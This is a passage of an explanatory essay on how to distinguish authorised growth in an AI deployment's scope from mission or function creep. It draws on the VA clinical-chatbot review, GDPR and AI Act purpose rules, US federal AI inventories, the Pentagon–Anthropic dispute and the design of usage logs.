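# Telling legitimate scaling apart from mission creep when monitoring AI deployments

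## What does it mean for an AI deployment to grow in scope?

Organisations usually bring in an AI system for a stated job, such as answering customers' questions or summarising case files. Over the following months, new groups of people often start using it, existing users give it other tasks, or someone connects it to more data and lets it act without a person checking each step. This growth can mean that the system works well and the people in charge have decided to rely on it more. It can also happen without anyone deciding on it, and it can break rules. People commonly call the unwelcome kind mission creep, while scholars of surveillance and data protection call it function creep.

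The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health service for military veterans, gives its staff two general-purpose chatbots: VA GPT, which it built itself, and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Staff were using them to write medical notes, although VA leaders described them as comparable to search engines. The department's watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), reviewed an internal app where staff share prompts, the instructions they type into a chatbot. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) reports that 79 of the 135 prompts were clinical. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026), a news article on the findings, reports that 56 of those 79 were for drafting clinical notes.

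VA had not forbidden this. It had authorised both chatbots for work with patient information, and it ran training on clinical use. But it had not put their note-writing through the checks it applies to Ambient AI Scribe, a tool built to listen to consultations and draft the notes. VA classes that tool as "high-impact" AI under federal rules, which require safeguards such as testing before launch and human oversight. It had not given the chatbots that label, though they did much the same writing.

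The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines deployment as the process of putting an AI system into operational use. The word also refers to the resulting system, in use by a particular organisation for particular tasks, which is what people monitor. Copilot Chat at VA is one deployment, and the same product in a law firm is another. The provider builds or supplies the system, and the deployer puts it to use. For Copilot Chat at VA, Microsoft is the provider and VA is the deployer. For VA GPT, VA is both. The users are the deployer's staff or customers. VA's patients are not users of the chatbots, though a bad note can harm them.

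### Scope and volume

A deployment's scope is what it covers. Suppose that a housing association sets up an assistant to answer tenants' questions about repairs. Its scope could grow along six dimensions:

- Users: who puts the system to work. Building contractors might start using it alongside the tenants.
- Tasks: what people use it for. Questions about repairs might give way to questions about rent arrears.
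- Data: what information the system can read. Someone might connect it to tenants' payment histories.
- Permissions: what the system can do in other software, such as booking a plumber instead of explaining how to book one.
- Autonomy: how much the system does before a person checks. A clerk who used to approve each booking might switch to skimming a weekly list.
- Stakes: what a wrong output can cost somebody. A mistake about a dripping tap wastes an afternoon, and a mistake about an eviction notice can lose someone a home.

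The stakes of a deployment can rise with nothing else changing. Suppose housing officers used to read the assistant's summary alongside the tenant's file, and now read only the summary. The software does what it did before, but if the summary omits something, the officers now make their decision without it.

Volume is how much people use the deployment, and it can change independently of scope. Suppose the assistant handles 400 questions in October and 4,000 in January, because a cold snap has burst pipes across the estate. Volume has risen tenfold, but scope has not changed, because the same tenants are asking the same kind of question and the assistant has the same data and permissions. Suppose the total then returns to 400 a month, but 60 of those are requests from housing officers for letters threatening legal action over arrears, which the assistant drafts from payment records. A chart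 of monthly requests would show nothing unusual, even though users, tasks, data and stakes have all grown.

The VA case shows how easily people mistake one kind of figure for the other. The department could not measure how widely staff used the chatbots for clinical work. It could count activity on two internal discussion sites about AI, which had 10,997 and 4,835 active users over 90 days, and VA OIG treated those counts as a sign of the tools' popularity. Some news outlets then reported that more than 15,000 staff were using the chatbots. Bureaucracy Times could not find that number in the review and inferred that someone had added the two sites' counts together. Even a correct headcount would not have revealed the note-writing. The shared prompts did reveal it, but they show only what staff used the chatbots for, not how often. Staff also chose which prompts to upload, so 79 out of 135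 is not an estimate of the clinical share of all use.

A deployment's scope can also change unnoticed while its task stays the same. *Data Repurposing through Compatibility* (2023), a paper on European data-protection law, argues that changing a system's data or algorithm can amount to repurposing even when the computational task is unchanged, and that such changes should be checked again against the original purpose. Something similar happened at VA, where neither chatbot could search the web during the OIG's review, but the health service has since reported that Copilot Chat can. A clinician who types the same request as last year may now get an answer that draws on different material.

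Safeguards can also weaken while the purpose stays the same. The legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi, in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), traces this in Swedish surveillance law. A 2007 act let the security service monitor people to prevent terrorism, but only if it had particular reasons to think a specific individual would commit a serious crime. An evaluation found that standard hard to meet in practice. In 2015 legislators kept the aim but replaced the standard with a test of risk, which they set lower still for people linked to a dangerous organisation. The nearest equivalent in an AI deployment is dropping a review step because it slows the work down, which gives the system more autonomy even if every task stays on the approved list.

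### Mission creep and function creep

The phrase "mission creep" dates from 1993, when journalists at the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* used it to describe the United Nations mission in Somalia. The intervention began in late 1992 as an American humanitarian relief operation. By October 1993 it had turned into a search for a Somali warlord, and eighteen American military personnel had died in a battle.

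Writers on data systems mostly prefer the term "function creep" to "mission creep". *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, a review of research on monitoring during the COVID-19 pandemic, defines function creep as a slow change in what a data-processing system does, and mission creep as the expansion of a whole project beyond its aim, especially when it outlives the crisis that justified it. The reviewers counted 30 works that raised concerns about one or the other. They found the discussion largely speculative, since most authors based their arguments about what might follow the pandemic on earlier emergencies, such as the period after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

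For a long time, hundreds of publications a year used the term "function creep" although nobody had worked out what it meant. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data.

A system's proper activity is what it is supposed to do, which is not everything it can do. A teaching note on digital ethics, *function creep*, gives the example of a hammer, which can crush a skull although its function is to hit nails. Creep is a departure from a system's purpose, so it requires an existing system that already has one. A company that builds a new product for a new job may be unwise, but this is not creep because the product had no earlier purpose.

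The change must also be transformative, meaning a change in kind. A repairs assistant that becomes faster or more accurate, or that answers ten times as many questions, is still doing the same job, so these improvements don't meet the definition. If it starts drafting legal threats against tenants, the change does qualify, because an assistant that served tenants is now being used against them.

"Imperceptibly" is the hardest word in the definition. Koops notes that "creep" suggests slowness, invisibility and stealth, but a change can be imperceptible without being secret. Sweden, for example, expanded its surveillance powers through public legislation. As Naarttijärvi recounts in Verfassungsblog, an act of the early 1970s allowed preventive phone-tapping only against suspected members of terrorist organisations whom the state wanted to deport but could not, usually three people a year at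 most. In the late 1980s a committee considered extending the exception and called that out of the question. The 2007 act extended it anyway, and the government cited the old exception as proof that the new powers had a precedent. A 2012 law then gave law enforcement access to records of calls and phone locations without requiring any specific level of suspicion. Anyone could read each statute, but the total change escaped notice because lawmakers compared each step with the one before.

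The word "therewith" ties the last element, contestability, to this failure to notice the change. People argue about many innovations when they are announced, but with function creep no announcement prompts the argument. Koops uses this to distinguish function creep from innovation. The concern is partly about the change itself and partly that nobody has sufficiently acknowledged it as a transformation that calls for discussion. The same expansion could thus be creep in one organisation and innovation in another, depending on whether anyone raised it for discussion.

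*Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa* says that function creep need not do harm. It gives the example of driving licences, which began as a road-safety measure and gradually became general proof of identity. Ethical worry usually starts, the paper adds, when the new function is less benign than the old one, and it cites a recurring shift from care towards control.

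*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) reads Koops as describing expansion without an explicit decision. That reading is useful for monitoring, but it is narrower than Koops's definition, which also covers the Swedish case, where parliament explicitly approved each expansion. The paper also identifies a kind of change that the concept misses. A system can keep its official role but shift towards one way of performing it, as when a welfare office's software moves from supporting claimants towards controlling them. Checking the system against a list of approved tasks would not reveal this shift.

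Kornweitz argues that changing function is the "modus operandi" of algorithmic systems in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Companies build face recognition to be repurposed, for example, and that flexibility is a large part of what they sell. Kornweitz therefore objects to the concept of creep, which assumes that a system has a definite function and that departures from it are exceptions. Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, quotes a similar, earlier point about databases by the media scholar Mark Andrejevic. Andrejevic observes that the techniques for spotting customers about to change phone company can also be used to look for terrorists, which makes repurposing "all but irresistible".

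Kornweitz's most telling example involves no new function. The UN World Food Programme keeps biometric data on people who receive food aid, and local partners help enter it. When the programme announced a logistics partnership with Palantir, an American data-analytics and defence company, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying information to the United States. According to the programme, Palantir had no access to the personal data. The possibility of a new use alone put people in danger, and records of the system's activity would have shown no change.

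Kornweitz also argues that powerful parties usually write the purpose, and that when they call a departure "creep" they imply that everything else was under control. Repurposing can expose faults in the original purpose. Researchers studying an algorithm that scored patients' health risks worked out the patients' race, which the algorithm did not use. They found that it gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients because it used past spending on care to measure need. Kornweitz counts that study as a beneficial case of function creep.

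The objection is stronger now that there are general-purpose chatbots, because VA GPT, unlike a system for reading road signs, never had a single function to start from. But the objection shows only that, if change is normal, a monitor learns very little from a change in use alone and mostly has to find out how it came about. Kornweitz is less convincing in claiming that faith in control by design enables creep, since the essay argues for this without comparing systems that have built-in limits with systems that don't. The question of who sets the baseline remains. If the housing association alone decides what its assistant is for, it can write "tenancy management" in the file, and the arrears letters will never count as growth.

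### Three questions about a wider use

Three questions sort most cases of growth in scope:

- Did someone with authority decide on the wider use?
- Is there evidence that the system works there?
- Does the use break a law, contract or usage policy that applied to the user?

They combine the concerns above and are not an established test. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* contains the closest published equivalent, a test in which judges examine a system's original legal basis, the nature of the new use, the statute that authorises it, the limits on access and retention, the effects on people's rights and the arrangements for oversight. The test covers authority and rules well, but it doesn't cover whether the system does the new job well, which is often in doubt for an AI system.

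The Swedish history suggests reading the question about authority strictly. A decision should cover the entire change from what the organisation first approved, not only the latest small step. Evidence also has to come from the new use, because a year of good answers about boilers is no reason to trust the assistant with a legal threat.

Growth in scope counts as earned trust when someone with authority decided on it, evidence from the new use supports it, and it breaks no rule. It is drift when nobody with authority decided on it. It is misuse when it breaks a rule that applied to the user, including purpose limitation, the data-protection rule against reusing data for incompatible purposes. Drift in this sense is different from "model drift" and "data drift", which machine-learning engineers use to mean statistical changes in a model's performance or inputs.

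| Decided by someone with authority? | Evidence from the new use? | Breaks a rule? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Earned trust |
| Yes | No | No | Decided without evidence |
| No | Yes | No | Drift, though useful |
| No | No | No | Drift |
| Yes or no | Yes or no | Yes | Misuse |

Misuse has a single row because it is still misuse even if someone approved it or the system performs well. A police officer who looks up a former partner's car in a network of licence-plate cameras is misusing the network, however accurately the cameras read plates. So is a chief who orders an unlawful search, even with full authority over the network. Drift can also turn into misuse when a habit that nobody examined starts to break the law.

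VA's chatbots fit "decided without evidence" better than they fit drift. Leaders authorised the tools for patient data and encouraged clinical use without evidence that the chatbots wrote safe notes. They told the OIG, as Bureaucracy Times reports, that they had put rapid access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. Five months before VA OIG's full *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), inspectors warned in a memorandum that the health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI, and that the officials who introduced the chatbots had not coordinated with its patient-safety centre. The OIG later searched the system where staff report medical errors, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mention of AI. This offers little reassurance, because the system had no category for AI and nothing marked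 a note as the work of a chatbot. The OIG also cited a published study, not based on VA data, that found invented content in AI-written clinical documentation at a rate of 1.5 per cent, with 44 per cent of those errors major.

Whether anyone authorized the note-writing is also less clear than it looks. Field staff at the health service could develop or buy AI tools without formal approval, and one leader described the guidance as pushing risk management down to the lowest reasonable level. With that much delegation, it is hard to say whether the note-writing began without a decision or was covered by an earlier decision to let staff choose for themselves. By contrast, the department was preparing in September 2026 to expand the use of its purpose-built scribe in steps after trials, as Robles reported in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* (2026).

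The evidence behind a decision to deploy a tool can also become outdated. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, uses one AI tool to summarise asylum cases and another to search policy. In October 2026, the digital-rights group Open Rights Group reported in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that the tools now play a part in every asylum decision. It found that later spot checks of the summaries showed higher error rates than the pilot, and that the ministry's experts checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated between April and July. The group campaigns against such uses, so its framing deserves some caution. If its figures are right, though, the ministry began with one test result and got a worse one once the summary tool was in general use.

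The opposite combination, a use that people find valuable but nobody approved, occurred in the US city of Kingsland, Georgia. For an article in *Transformer*, the reporter Steven Hsieh obtained the ChatGPT history of the city manager, Lee Spell, which covers 1,974 sessions between November 2023 and September 2026. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) summarises Hsieh's findings. Spell had ChatGPT draft complete ordinances and policies from single prompts. One anti-discrimination policy passed four days after its prompt, with only the contact details changed. Spell told Hsieh that every ordinance receives human review. Nobody told the city council about the AI drafting before it voted.

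Whether anyone with authority decided to use ChatGPT to draft laws depends on whose authority counts. A city manager can plausibly choose how to prepare a draft, but the council makes the law, and it had no chance to consider whether it wanted to vote on text from a chatbot. The drafts passed quickly, which shows that they were convenient but not that they were sound. Kingsland had no documented policy on AI use, so Spell did not break one. The city therefore also had no written statement of what ChatGPT was for, so even a reviewer with all 1,974 sessions could not identify the session at which the city's use outgrew its purpose.

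## What stated purpose should growth be measured against?

Kingsland lacked a baseline, which is a record of a deployment's approved scope. Monitors rely on usage indicators, which are quantities computed from records of use, and they can interpret an indicator only by comparing it with a baseline.

Suppose the housing association's repairs assistant handles 1,000 requests in a month: 700 tenants' questions about repairs, 200 tenants' questions about rent arrears, and 100 requests from housing officers for letters about arrears. An obvious indicator is the share of requests outside the approved tasks, but for the same log this share depends on how the association worded the approval. If it approved the assistant "to answer tenants' questions about repairs", the share is 30 per cent. If it approved the assistant "to answer tenants' questions", the share is 10 per cent, and if the file just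 has "tenancy management", it is zero.

An organisation with no written purpose for its AI deployment could use the first month's activity as its baseline. This would reveal change, such as a rise in arrears letters from 2 to 10 per cent of requests. But it would also treat everything people did in the first month as approved, including things they should not have done, and flag expansions that managers had properly decided on.

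Several sets of rules already require organisations to write down purposes. EU data-protection law requires a purpose for personal data, the EU's AI Act requires one for a system, and US federal policy requires one for a government agency's use of a system.

### Purposes for data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the most developed rules on stated purposes. Article 5(1)(b) allows organisations to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and forbids later processing that is incompatible with those purposes. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) calls these requirements purpose specification and compatible use. The specified purpose is the baseline, and the compatible use requirement limits how far an organisation may depart from it.

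The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) sets out the reasoning behind the rule most fully. The Working Party, an advisory body of European data-protection authorities, was interpreting the 1995 directive that the GDPR later replaced, but the GDPR kept the key phrases. The Working Party wrote that purpose limitation inhibits "mission creep", and that people who hand over data usually have expectations about its use that are worth honouring.

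In the Working Party's view, a purpose has to be detailed enough to show which processing it does and doesn't cover. "Marketing purposes" and "future research" are usually too vague without more detail, and "tenancy management" probably would be too. The Working Party also warned against long, legalistic descriptions, which tend to consist of disclaimers. An organisation may group related activities under one overall purpose, but it should not use a broad purpose to justify activities only remotely connected with the original one. One reason to put the purpose in writing is so that people can compare later uses with it.

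A new use can be compared with the stated purpose in two ways. A formal assessment checks whether the original wording covers the new use. The Working Party thought this looked objective but would encourage organisations to draft their purposes broadly. It preferred a substantive assessment, which considers how people would understand the purpose in context. If the stated purpose doesn't match what the organisation does, what it does counts for more than the wording. Software that sorts requests into "approved" and "not approved" can only make a formal assessment.

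A new use may still be compatible with the original purpose. In the Working Party's example, a retailer that delivers organic vegetable boxes can use a customer's address for each week's delivery without further thought. It has to analyse whether a new use is compatible before it sends vouchers for dairy products based on past purchases or passes the customer's details to a butcher. If it secretly gives bigger discounts to Windows users than to Apple users, the use is very likely incompatible, because a reasonable customer would object.

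Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for doubtful cases. The Working Party had urged legislators to adopt four, one of which the final text splits in two. Suppose the housing association is in an EU country and has kept three years of tenants' messages to the repairs assistant. It now wants the assistant to search them for signs of people living in flats without being on the tenancy agreement. Tenants mention such things in passing, for example by writing that a brother-in-law will be home to let the plumber in.

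- Link between the purposes: this is weak. The association collected the messages so that it could mend things, and hunting for unauthorised occupants is not a natural next step.
- Context, including the relationship between the people and the organisation: tenants have to report repairs to their landlord and can't easily switch to another one. The Working Party wanted a stricter assessment where people had little choice. Few tenants would expect a message about a boiler to start an investigation.
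- Nature of the data: some messages will mention a child's asthma or a parent's wheelchair. The GDPR gives health data special protection, and the more sensitive the data, the less room there is for reuse.
- Possible consequences: a household could lose its home, perhaps because the assistant misread a remark about a visitor.
- Safeguards: these can sometimes make up for weaknesses elsewhere. Common ones are replacing names with codes and making sure that nobody uses the data for decisions about individuals. Neither works here, because the association wants to act against particular households.

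The search therefore looks incompatible. The same test would probably let the association use the messages to work out which blocks need new boilers. That purpose is close to repairs, tenants would expect it, nobody is likely to lose a home over it, and staff can remove the names first.

The test is weak because it gives no weights to the factors and the organisation that wants the new use carries out the assessment. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, call the criteria "somewhat insubstantial and arbitrary". An organisation can also avoid the test by getting people's consent to the new use, but that consent is worth little if they cannot realistically refuse. The Working Party was stricter under the old directive, where a new legal ground alone could not justify an incompatible use.

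Data-protection law also covers only part of what can grow. The association could expand the assistant's permissions by letting it book plumbers, or its autonomy by no longer checking its replies, while still using tenants' data only for the purpose it first stated.

### Purposes for systems

In the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of the AI Act's definitions, an AI system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of that use. The provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material are the evidence for it. A provider that advertises a chatbot for sorting job applicants would therefore struggle to argue that it didn't intend that use.

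This gives the provider a lot of control over the baseline. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier worry that providers will state a harmless purpose to keep a system out of the Act's "high-risk" category, which carries the heaviest duties. They think a supervisory authority should determine the purpose, based on what people could use the system for. A deployer's problem is more practical, because the provider's purpose is usually much broader than the job the deployer has in mind. A general office assistant, for example, may be intended for drafting, searching and summarising anything at all. The provider's intended purpose can serve as an outer limit, but the deployer still has to write a narrower purpose.

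The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Such use does not have to break any rule, so much of what the Act calls misuse is closer to drift. If a provider sells a tool for searching medical guidance and doctors start writing patient notes with it, that could be misuse in the Act's sense even if every hospital policy allowed it. Providers of high-risk systems have to consider such misuse when they assess risks, so not having been told about a use is a poor defence if it was easy to predict.

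A "substantial modification" is a change made after release that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or change the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Connecting a system to new software could qualify, and so could using an unaltered system for a different job.

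Article 25 attaches legal duties to these definitions. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 25*, as amended, a deployer takes on a provider's duties in three situations: it puts its own name on a high-risk system, it substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or it changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. The third situation expressly includes general-purpose systems. The duties include technical documentation, quality management and a conformity assessment, which together are a great deal of work that an organisation buying office software may not have planned for.

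CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* illustrates this with Microsoft's Copilot. Suppose Microsoft's usage policy forbids filtering job applications, but someone at a company starts screening CVs with Copilot anyway. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk areas, so the company may have become the provider of a high-risk system. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb" because companies might not notice that they have become providers. Article 25 does not say whether one recruiter acting alone can change a system's purpose on the company's behalf. This gap matters because drift often starts with that kind of individual habit.

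When a deployer becomes the provider in this way, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system. It must still help the new provider, and amendments from July 2026 specify this help in more detail, such as disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that the system should not be turned into a high-risk one. Providers therefore have a reason to write such exclusions, which are also useful baselines.

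As of December 2026, though, Article 25 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The definitions had already started to apply, according to a European Commission timeline (2025). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to the changes from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists the next dates.

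| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| GDPR purpose limitation and compatibility test | Since 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act definitions, including "intended purpose" | Since 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act duties for providers of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025 |
| New AI Act bans on sexual images of people without consent and on child sexual abuse material | Since 2 December 2026 |
| Article 25 and other high-risk duties, for listed areas such as recruitment and public benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
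| The same duties, for AI in regulated products such as lifts | From 2 August 2028 |

A deployer breaks the new bans only if it uses a system for the purpose of generating or manipulating the forbidden material. A provider can break them without intending that use if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

Because of the postponement, a deployer that lets a system slide into a high-risk use before December 2027 may end up with lighter duties than one that makes the same change openly a year later. High-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply get a grace period that lasts as long as their design stays the same. A system's scope often grows without a design change, because people use the same software for something else.

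### Purposes for an agency's uses

US federal policy comes closer to what a monitor needs, because it makes the organisation using the system describe the use. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires most federal agencies to list their AI use cases at least once a year and publish the list. The memorandum classes a use as "high-impact" when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. For those uses, agencies must write an impact assessment that includes the intended purpose, and must monitor for changes in the context of use.

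An agency's annual inventory lists uses rather than products, so one chatbot can have several entries, and outsiders can compare them from year to year. But the inventory is updated too rarely to catch a habit that spreads in a few weeks. The agency also writes its own entries and decides which uses to label high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs had not given that label to its note-writing chatbots. An inventory can only record uses the agency already knows about, so it often misses drift.

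### Models with no single purpose

All these rules work best when a system has one main purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European research centre on regulation, points out that intended purpose is harder to discern for general-purpose systems and for agentic systems, which carry out tasks with some independence. The Act defines a general-purpose AI system by its capability to serve a variety of purposes. The earlier *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020) reported the argument that purpose limitation fails for AI because designers cannot identify every relevant purpose in advance. The response suggested that organisations consider each new purpose as it arises and then ask the people concerned for consent.

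Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to go further and attach a purpose to the trained model. They imagine a hospital research group that trains a model to detect depression and anxiety from recordings of patients' voices. The patients took part to improve psychiatric treatment. An insurance company then obtains the model and runs it on phone calls from people applying for insurance. If the model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not restrict the transfer. The regulation applies once the insurer analyses an applicant's voice, but by then the applicant may have to consent or go without insurance.

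The proposed rule would allow people to train, use and pass on a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone training a model would have to trace the data's original purpose, even if the data was now anonymous. They would also have to assess risky secondary uses, including unintended ones, and register the model with a public authority if any were high-risk. For some open-source models, the authority could require "hosted access", where the developer keeps the model on its own computers and outsiders send it requests.

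Critics of purpose limitation in this field usually object that large datasets are valuable because they lead to unexpected findings. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that their rule targets the reuse of the finished model, and that patients will be more willing to give data for research if they trust that it will be used only for research. This is a good answer for the voice model, where the original purpose is clear and the new one works against people like those who supplied the data.

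The rule is less convincing for a large language model, whose training text comes from millions of people writing for many different reasons. A strict reading would forbid most uses of such a model, and a loose one would permit nearly all of them. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's definition limits a model to its original purposes, but elsewhere they allow "compatible" ones, which brings back the test they criticise in the GDPR. An entry in the register would also reveal little about what a particular organisation was doing, because almost any capable general-purpose model could screen job applicants or assess benefit claims and would therefore have to be listed.

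Purpose limitation could still be worth applying to specialised models trained on sensitive data. For general-purpose models, it makes more sense to state the purpose of each deployment. A model may have no single purpose, but a council that installs one has some reason for doing so and can write it down.

### A scope statement for a council assistant

A council in an EU country might buy an assistant built on a general-purpose model to help with housing benefit, a payment towards the rent of people on low incomes. The council could write a one-page scope statement that allows the assistant to draft replies to enquiries and summarise case files, but not to recommend payment decisions.

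| Item | What the council approved |
|---|---|
| Users | The 40 officers in the housing-benefit team |
| Tasks | Drafting replies to housing-benefit enquiries, and summarising housing-benefit case files |
| Excluded tasks | Recommending or predicting whether to grant, change, suspend or recover a payment; any work on other benefits |
| Data | The enquiry, the claimant's housing-benefit file and the published benefit rules |
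| Permissions | Reading those files and saving drafts, but not sending messages or changing records |
| Autonomy | An officer reads every reply before sending it |
| Stakes | Officers consult the case file itself, and not only the summary, before deciding a claim |
| Authority | The head of benefits approved this scope on 2 March 2026 for twelve months, and is the only person who can widen it, in writing and after a test of the new use |

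Most of these rows give a monitor something to check, such as whether anyone outside the team has an account or whether the assistant has opened files about other benefits. To check the row on stakes, the monitor will need records from the case-file system as well as the assistant's log. The statement sets no limit on the number of enquiries, since that is a matter of volume. The council should keep the original statement when it renews the approval, so that reviewers can measure the total change.

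The hardest boundary to draw is between summarising and recommending. A summary may state that the claimant reported a higher income from May. If it adds that the claimant "no longer appears to qualify", it in effect recommends a decision, although a log would still record the task as a summary. A summary could also steer an officer by leaving out facts in the claimant's favour. Short examples of acceptable and unacceptable output would help more here than a longer definition of "recommend".

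This boundary also matters legally, because the AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for benefits. If the assistant began recommending payment decisions after December 2027, the council would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. The approved summaries are close to being a high-risk use themselves, though the Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human's assessment.

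### A baseline in dispute

The council can decide its own baseline. When a provider and a deployer want different baselines, someone has to have the final say. In 2026, the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic fought publicly over who had it.

In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for national security. Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* reports that the department was using the company's Claude models for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include standard "any lawful use" language within 180 days, which contradicted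 the existing agreement. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to drop its exclusions. If it refused, he said, the department might stop using Claude, label the company a "supply chain risk", or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards.

The department's argument was mainly about who decides. Its spokesperson, Sean Parnell, wrote that it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but would "not let ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions. He also said the restrictions could jeopardise critical military operations. This argument has some merit, because an elected government, unlike a software company, answers to voters and courts for how it uses force.

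Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had different reasons for the two exclusions. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but argued that current AI was not reliable enough to power them. He objected that some surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with what AI can do. He also called the threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security.

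Alan Rozenshtein, a legal scholar quoted in Security Management, thought the underlying fault was Congress's, because it had not legislated on either subject. The existing limits on autonomous weapons were the department's own policy, which it could change.

Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued in March, and Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked both measures. On 27 August 2026 she ruled that the designation was unlawful. *Judge* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes her finding that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government. Lin saw no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* adds that the department kept pursuing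 work with Anthropic after the designation, which Lin thought inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. The government was expected to appeal, and a separate case about a designation under another statute was still pending in the federal appeals court in Washington.

The ruling established that the government could not penalise Anthropic in this way for its views, but left open whether military contracts should allow all lawful uses. Neither the inventory rules nor the AI Act would have helped, since OMB's memorandum exempts the Defense Department from listing its uses and the AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

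Usage logs could not have settled the dispute either. Suppose a complete log showed that analysts had used Claude to search the phone records of two million Americans, and suppose a court would have found the search lawful. The search would fall within "all lawful purposes", but it would cross one of only two lines in Anthropic's terms. Both sides could accept every entry in the log and still disagree about what the department was allowed to do.

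A log with no such searches would not resolve the dispute either, because the dispute was about what the department could do later. Parnell said that the department did not want weapons without human involvement, so a log showing no such weapons would be consistent with both sides' accounts. Someone also has to define "mass" surveillance and a "fully" autonomous weapon before anyone can count cases of either. That means deciding, for example, whether a thousand people's records are enough, or whether an officer who approves targets in batches of fifty counts as human involvement.

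"All lawful purposes" is also an odd baseline because it approves every lawful task in advance, so a shift from one lawful task to another never counts as drift. The baseline also changes with the law. If Congress or the courts permit a new kind of surveillance, the approved scope widens that day, even if nobody has amended the contract or tested whether Claude can do the job well.

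## What do deployment logs record, and who can read them?

Usage indicators mostly come from deployment logs, which software records each time somebody uses a system. A log can show where use has exceeded the approved scope only if its entries contain the right details and the right people can read them.

### One log entry

The council's housing-benefit assistant might produce an entry like this one in July 2026, four months after the head of benefits approved its scope.

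| Field | Entry | Dimension of scope it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday 14 July, 16:52 | None alone, but it dates changes in the others |
| Account | Officer 31 | Users |
| Team | Benefit fraud | Users |
| Task | Summarise case file | Tasks |
| Data touched | A housing-benefit file and a council-tax account | Data |
| Tool called | Read file, save draft | Permissions |
| Approval | Officer accepted the summary unchanged after 6 seconds | Autonomy |
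| Outcome | Officer suspended the payment next day without opening the case file | Stakes |

The task is on the approved list, so a monitor who checked only the task field would find nothing wrong. But the head of benefits had approved the assistant for the housing-benefit team, not for fraud investigators. The approved data did not include council-tax accounts, and officers were supposed to read the case file itself before deciding a claim.

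The account and team fields identify the user only if staff have their own logins. When an AI agent carries out a series of steps on its own, every entry may list the same technical account, so a reader cannot tell whom the agent was working for. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), includes traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

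The task field is less reliable because a user or software has to choose the label. Users may pick it from a menu or type in a reason, as police officers do when they search licence-plate camera networks. Otherwise, software infers the task from the text.

The tool field records only the permissions that the assistant has used, and the assistant may have others. If an administrator gives it permission in May to change payment records, but nobody asks it to do so before July, the log won't show that permission until then. A monitor therefore has to check the system's settings as well.

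The approval field shows only that an officer accepted this summary, not that the head of benefits agreed to let the fraud team use the assistant. Any record of that agreement will be in an email or an amended scope statement. Someone has to add the outcome from the council's case files.

### Content and metadata

Everything in the table is metadata, meaning information about who was involved, when the use happened, and which files and tools the assistant used. The content is what the officer typed, what the files contained and what the assistant wrote.

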